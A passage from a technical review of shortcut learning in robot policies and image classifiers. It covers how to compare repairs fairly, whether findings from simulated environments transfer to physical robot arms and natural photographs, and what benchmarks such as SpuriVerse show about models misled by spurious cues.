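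Tong and colleagues report that CIFT raised the success rates of π0 and Diffusion Policy on a physical two-armed robot by more than 54% in unfamiliar conditions. The comparison policies trained only on real data, so this result combines the effect of adding synthetic data with the effect of choosing its proportion carefully. Separating the two would require robot trials with the same generated videos mixed in other proportions.

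### Which comparisons are fair?

A benchmark should compare a repair with a policy trained on the same data. DILL's same-data control and PerturBot's misplaced distractors both meet this standard, and both changed the interpretation of the results. Other comparisons are less strict. For example, PerturBot with 125 demonstrations matched ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000, but the demonstration count leaves out the recordings of random and failed motion.

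Repairs should also be compared on correlations of the same strength. Task scrubbing raised π0's crossed success in LIBERO to 48% and DILL reached 58%, but these results don't show that DILL is better, because both the underlying policies and the correlations differed. The viewpoint identified the task completely in Gerigk and colleagues' two-task test, but only narrowed ten tasks down to five in Kim and colleagues' test. A fair test would train the same policy on the same demonstrations with each method. A repair that adds counterexamples, such as PerturBot's distractors, should be compared with another way of adding the same number of counterexamples.

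Researchers should choose a method's settings without using the crossed test. Gerigk and colleagues selected w for each policy by looking at crossed success and the shortcut rate in one training run, and the chosen values ranged from 0.175 to 12. An engineer who doesn't know the cue couldn't do this, and the researchers say that setting w from familiar data alone is still an open problem. Their experiment on a physical arm came closer to this standard because it reused the values from LIBERO. With both the cup's colour and the background as cues, crossed success rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the variant with the earlier vision-language model. These figures are from one training run per condition, but they suggest that a setting chosen with one cue can work for another.

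## Do findings from built environments hold for real robots and natural images?

Suppose a policy for the two-bowl scene reaches for the wrong bowl in most crossed episodes. A researcher who concludes that backdrops mislead robots in people's homes is making three claims, about measurement, cause and transfer. The first is that the test detected reliance on the backdrop rather than, for instance, trouble with an unfamiliar picture. The second is that the policy learned this reliance from the link in its training data and failed because of it. The third is that other robots, trained on data in which nobody planted a cue, would fail in the same way.

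Any of these can be false while the others are true. A network can rely on a cue but almost never make a mistake because of it. A cue that makes a policy fail in a simulator may be harmless in ordinary data because it is too weakly correlated with the task there.

### Reliance without failure

A study of train photographs shows that how much a classifier relies on a cue can differ greatly from how often that cue makes it fail. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, trained a linear classifier on features from the pretrained network DINOv3 to tell freight cars from passenger cars in unaltered ImageNet pictures. To look for cues, they used a program that represents an image as a combination of about 6,000 learned features, changes one of them, generates the edited picture and runs the classifier again. They counted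 a changed answer only if the new picture showed that the intended feature had moved in the intended direction.

One influential feature was a view down a railway track. Editing it changed the classifier's prediction in 40 verified cases, and the classifier labelled pictures of empty track as freight cars. Yet among the test pictures with tracks, it misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Further training on edited pictures raised average accuracy across the four groups (freight or passenger cars, with or without tracks) from 96.4% to 97.2%. Correcting a single freight car with tracks would raise that average by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole improvement.

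The editing step also shows why a measure taken inside a network, such as the action margin for robot policies, needs checking against behaviour. In a second task, telling fireboats from lifeboats, a feature that an automatic labeller had named "hertfordshire" changed the answer of a simplified copy of the classifier 309 times, the second-highest count of any feature. Only four of those changes occurred again when the program generated the pictures and ran the real classifier. Editing a photograph can, however, change more than intended. The track edits often rebuilt the whole scene, whereas a simulator can change only the backdrop.

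### Two cameras and a physical arm

Xing and colleagues repeated their viewpoint experiment on a physical robot arm watched by two cameras. One set of demonstrations showed one target object, with its instruction, from the first camera. The other set showed a second object and instruction from the second camera. The researchers fine-tuned π0 on both sets and tested it with the pairings swapped. They then tried two ways of weakening the link between viewpoint and task.

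| Training data | Shortcut degree | Crossed success |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| The same, plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The shortcut therefore also appears with real cameras, though it is weaker than in the worst simulated cases, where policies relied entirely on the viewpoint. All the scores are multiples of 0.05, which is consistent with 20 trials per condition. If so, the rise from 4 successes to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two remedies (15 against 11) could easily be.

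The third object weakens the link without adding any counterexamples. Suppose each camera recorded its own object and the third object equally often. The task then has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the viewpoint 1 bit, and they share 0.5 bits, so the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to

2 × 0.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.4

But the data still never show the first object from the second camera. A policy could fit every demonstration by checking only whether the instruction names the third object and otherwise choosing based on the viewpoint. Such a policy would fail every crossed trial, but π0 did not learn this rule. The beach pictures in *Spawrious* had a similar role, yet misleading backgrounds still lowered accuracy there, so neutral examples of this kind won't always be enough.

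ZeroNVS, a program that generates a scene from a new angle, redrew every image from the other camera's position, so the synthetic images show each object from the other viewpoint. A policy that could detect traces of the generator could still learn a different shortcut, because from the first camera's viewpoint, all the training pictures for the first object are real and all those for the second are synthetic. It could learn that a real picture from the first camera means the first object. No training example contradicts this rule, and every picture in the crossed test is real. The low shortcut degree suggests that π0 mostly didn't learn the rule, although the rule could explain some of the remaining 0.15. Passing the original views through the same program would remove this shortcut.

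Both remedies also gave the policy more training data, and the published comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the same amount of extra ordinary data. The extra data alone probably doesn't explain their effect, because doubling the ordinary demonstrations in the PerturBot experiments barely reduced reliance on the shortcut, although those experiments used a different task.

### Swapping objects between scenes

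The policies that reached for a coke can when told to move a spoon had been trained on real images but tested on simulated ones, and this change might have caused the error. To rule out this explanation, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on successful episodes collected in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of two real robot datasets, so that training and test images came from the same source. π0 still failed completely to follow the instruction in unfamiliar combinations of scene and instruction.

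The researchers then used a program that cuts objects out of the training images and swaps them between scenes, so that a scene no longer predicts which object the robot should handle. With these images added, π0 followed instructions better and reached for the right object more often. The researchers measured shortcut behaviour instead of task success because cutting out objects cleanly is difficult. In the preprint, they claim that augmentation helped in both simulation and the real world, but the abstract of the conference version by Xing and colleagues mentions only the SIMPLER simulator.

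### Removing the suspect demonstrations

Another way to test whether a cue caused a failure is to remove the demonstrations that taught the robot to rely on it. In the physical bookshelf task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, doing so raised success from 44% to 84%. The robot and the task stayed the same, so the change in training data probably explains the improvement, though chance differences between training runs could also explain it.

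However, filtering may have had an effect besides breaking the link with the background. Horizontal and vertical pulls were equally common at first, so removing horizontal pulls also made vertical ones more common overall. A policy that had only become more inclined to pull vertically would do better with stacked books in front of any background. Testing both kinds of shelf in front of both backgrounds would separate the two effects.

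A comparison of two models on a physical arm also gives some evidence of transfer. Before any repair, SmolVLA did better in Gerigk and colleagues' crossed trials than the variant with an earlier vision-language model, as it had in the simulated experiment with coloured mats. However, SmolVLA's success rate was much higher in the physical trials (47.5%) than in the simulated ones (5%).

### Do simulated and physical scores agree?

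Pumacay and colleagues compared simulation with reality more systematically. They built physical copies of four tasks from THE COLOSSEUM: inserting a square peg, sliding a block, scooping with a spatula and setting up chess pieces. They 3D-printed the objects to match the simulated ones and varied their size, colour and texture, as well as the lighting, table, camera position and clutter. The simulated and physical results had an R² of 0.614. For a simple linear relationship, the simulated scores would account for about 61% of the variation in the physical ones.

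That is close enough to help an engineer decide which conditions to try on a real arm, but too loose to predict a particular result. The benchmark also tests a different problem from shortcut learning, because its standard training data contain none of these variations. They first appear in the test, like the green wall in the two-bowl scene. A simulator might accurately predict how much an unfamiliar table lowers a policy's performance and still be wrong about whether the policy will treat a brown table as a signal to go left.

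The researchers also collected training demonstrations on the physical robot arm, so their result compares training and testing in a simulator with training and testing on the arm. It does not show how a policy trained in the simulator would perform on the arm.

### Fragmented robot data

Planted links are more informative if real datasets contain similar ones. Xing and colleagues looked for them in 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment. They took the first image of each episode, used two pretrained networks to turn it into a list of features, and calculated the diversity of each sub-dataset as

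S = 1 / average of e^(−t‖x − y‖²)

where x and y are the features of two images from the sub-dataset and t is a constant, set to 20. S is 1 if all the images have identical features and grows as they become more varied. The robot sub-datasets scored far below common collections of photographs. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset designed to be varied, was lower by several orders of magnitude.

The formula exaggerates such gaps because S grows exponentially with squared distance, so the ranking is more meaningful than the size of the gap. If every pair of images in one collection had a squared distance of 0.5, and every pair in another had 1, their scores would differ by a factor of about 22,000.

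The sub-datasets also had little in common. Only 3.7% of the possible pairs of sub-datasets shared any task. Three cases show why this matters for some datasets more than others:

- In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so the images fall into clusters that don't reveal what the robot should do.
- In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people's activity changed the background over time while the tasks were changing too, which linked background and task.
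- In CMU Stretch, separate scenes contain separate tasks.

The researchers could not measure how object positions or grasps varied across these collections. Their analysis shows that the conditions for shortcut learning are common in pooled robot data, but it does not show which cues the policies learned.

Xing and colleagues also support their account by pointing out that developers have moved away from using the whole pool. The RT-X models used only 11 heavily filtered sub-datasets, while π0.5 and Gemini Robotics rely mostly on other data, in which their developers fixed some factors and varied others. This support is indirect, since developers could have other reasons for choosing different data.

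### The fireboat and the water jet

ImageNet's fireboats often appear with jets of water, which earlier researchers had documented as a spurious cue. But when Bender and colleagues trained their classifier on the unaltered images of fireboats and lifeboats, it classified between 99.6% and 100% of held-out images correctly. The cue therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy to correct.

They therefore strengthened the link between water jets and fireboats by keeping a fireboat picture in the training set only if an automatic feature detector found a water jet, and a lifeboat picture only if it didn't. They set aside 520 of the two classes' 2,600 pictures for validation and testing. Of the remaining 2,080, 1,406 passed the filter, so the detector's result must have matched the class in about 68% of the training pictures before filtering, compared with 100% afterward.

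Even the perfect link had a limited effect on accuracy. The new classifier was right on 98.8% of test images with a jet and 93.4% of those without one. Training on edited pictures raised these figures to 99.3% and 98.1%. The images without a jet include lifeboats, which a classifier relying on the jet would still label correctly, so accuracy on fireboats without a jet was probably below 93.4%. Still, the effect is far smaller than in Coloured MNIST.

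Several differences could explain this. DINOv3 had already learned detailed visual features from other data, and the classifier added only a linear layer. The boat labels also had no deliberate noise, so the jet lacked the advantage over the boat's appearance that colour has over shape in Coloured MNIST. Still, the experiment shows that finding a cue in natural data, even one plausibly linked to the label, is not enough to conclude that it causes errors.

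### Repairs on drawings and photographs

Methods that remove a planted shortcut can also do much less for natural images. Bender and colleagues measure repairs by their gain, the share of the remaining error that a repair removes:

Gain = (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before)

Here A is accuracy averaged equally over all combinations of class and cue. One test uses Square, a synthetic dataset in which the classifier judges the brightness of a small square and the background's brightness agrees with the answer 98% of the time. Another uses photographs of crocodiles and lizards from the NICO++ collection, with the animals' surroundings as the cue.

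| Method | Gain on Square | Gain on NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| P-ClArC, which removes the cue's direction from the features | 56.2% | −5.0% |
| RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to that direction | 56.2% | 10.7% |
| Training on edited pictures | 80.1% | 16.3% |

Every method gained less on the photographs, and P-ClArC, which had tied for second place on Square, made the classifier worse. Bender and colleagues suggest that P-ClArC and RR-ClArC work poorly here because the cue is the whole background rather than a small artefact. Even the best gain on NICO++ was modest, from 57% accuracy to 64%.

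The table doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the two datasets differ in many other ways and the first four NICO++ results come from an earlier paper. But an engineer who chose a repair by its score on Square alone could have picked one that didn't help on the photographs or made results worse.

### Starting from real mistakes

The studies so far begin with a cue and look for failures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked in the opposite direction. They argue that existing benchmarks use contrived settings and narrow tasks, although they consider such benchmarks useful for studying what a model learns from skewed data. Their own benchmark, SpuriVerse, starts from mistakes that a large vision-language model made on existing questions about images:

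1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation might explain. It proposed 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each accepted case, they generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same.
4. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue present. This left 124 types of spurious correlation.

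In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model identifies the weather as rain. In another, a person walks with ski poles, and the model identifies the activity as skiing.

The 124 cases come from about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. That percentage is a poor estimate of how many errors shortcuts cause, because GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed many such errors. Reviewers rejected almost nine in ten of its suggestions, so a plausible explanation based on a cue is often wrong.

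Generated images allow some of the control of a built environment when studying cases found in real data, but ten images per group is a small sample. If a model's true accuracy were 80% both with and without the cue, chance would produce a gap of 30 points or more about 8% of the time. With three models making independent errors, about one case in five would pass by chance. Of the reviewed cases, 64% passed, so chance cannot explain most of them, though it may explain some.

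The published scores date from June 2025 and cover 15 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced these with newer models, so the scores don't describe current systems.

| Test | Range across the 15 models |
|---|---|
| Original images with a misleading cue | 15.3% to 37.9% |
| Generated images with the cue | 23.4% to 51.5% |
| Ordinary questions from the same benchmarks | 64.0% to 85.5% |

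Random guessing would score 40.7%, so every model did worse than chance on the original images. This is partly because the researchers chose images on which GPT-4o had answered the questions wrongly, which makes its 15.3% unsurprising and also disadvantages models with similar weaknesses. For the generated images, the researchers' last step was to select groups on which at least one model did badly, but they did not choose individual images for GPT-4o's errors.

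SpuriVerse tests whether a model gives too much weight to a useful cue. An umbrella, for example, is real evidence of rain, and a model that cannot see the sky should probably use it, but trusting it over visible sunshine is a mistake. Most built environments instead test whether a model uses a cue that has no bearing on the answer, such as a painted backdrop.

### From generated images to real ones

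SpuriVerse also provides evidence that fine-tuning on generated images can improve a model's accuracy on real images with spurious correlations it did not see in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the correlations and tested it on real images containing others. Its accuracy was 35.2% before fine-tuning, 45.6% after fine-tuning on the original images, and 78.4% after fine-tuning on the generated ones. There were ten generated images for every original, so quantity may explain much of the difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning.

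The improvement came with a drop of about 14% on ordinary questions. The researchers suggest that models depend on shortcuts for some of their usual performance. Another possible explanation is that the tempting answer was wrong in every training image, so the model may have learned to avoid tempting answers. This would improve its answers when an umbrella is misleading but worsen them when an umbrella does mean rain. Paired tests address the same problem in robotics, and training on both kinds of umbrella picture would help distinguish the two explanations.

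Telling models to watch for misleading features had a smaller effect. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of random guessing, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about two points.

### Objections to built environments

A common objection to built environments is that the researcher chooses the cue, usually a single one that is easy to plant, while real scenes contain many. The results from UrbanCars and SmolVLA showed that resistance to one cue may not extend to another. Researchers can still use a single planted cue to study how that cue affects a policy, but these results count against using it to declare one model or repair more robust in general.

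Designers also favour extreme agreement rates, often a perfect link. This is a serious objection for photographs, since the water jet agreed with the class only about 68% of the time before Bender and colleagues filtered the data. It is less serious for pooled robot data. If two laboratories share no tasks and film from different positions, each viewpoint corresponds to a separate set of tasks, with no counterexamples in the pooled data. A perfect link between two tasks and two viewpoints is still simpler than the real case, where a viewpoint usually narrows the choice to several tasks.

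Many of the early experiments used small networks trained from scratch, so they do not show whether larger, pretrained models have the same problem. Pretraining can protect a model from a shortcut, but it does not always do so. With DINOv3's features, the fireboat classifier stayed above 93% on images without a jet, even though jets and fireboats were perfectly correlated in training. π0 was pretrained on large robot datasets, but after fine-tuning it still relied on the camera shortcut on a physical arm.

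An environment can also contain cues that its author didn't intend. Two rendered backdrops may cast different light on the bowls, or an image generator may leave traces, as in the synthetic viewpoints. A useful control is to train a second policy with random backdrops, which removes the planted link, and run the same crossed test. If that policy also fails, the planted link can't fully explain the first policy's failure. This control can still miss an unintended cue that matters only in combination with the planted one.

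### What a toy can prove

A built environment can disprove a general claim without resembling the real world, because a counterexample only has to meet the claim's conditions. Sorting stars from moons has no practical use, but the example from Geirhos and colleagues still refutes the claim that high accuracy on held-out data shows that a network has learned the intended rule. Similarly, one fine-tuned π0 that follows the camera refutes the claim that pretraining on large robot datasets prevents this.

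Toy environments can also test diagnostic tools, as Adebayo and colleagues did with explanation methods. If a tool fails when the researcher knows the right answer, engineers have little reason to trust it on data where nobody knows the answer.

Success in a toy environment is weaker evidence that a method will work on natural images. P-ClArC removed more than half of the remaining error on Square, a toy dataset, but added error on NICO++, a dataset of natural images. Toy environments also can't show how often a shortcut occurs in practice, because the designer chooses how often the cue appears and how closely it agrees with the answer. Estimating that frequency requires data in which the designer did not set these values.
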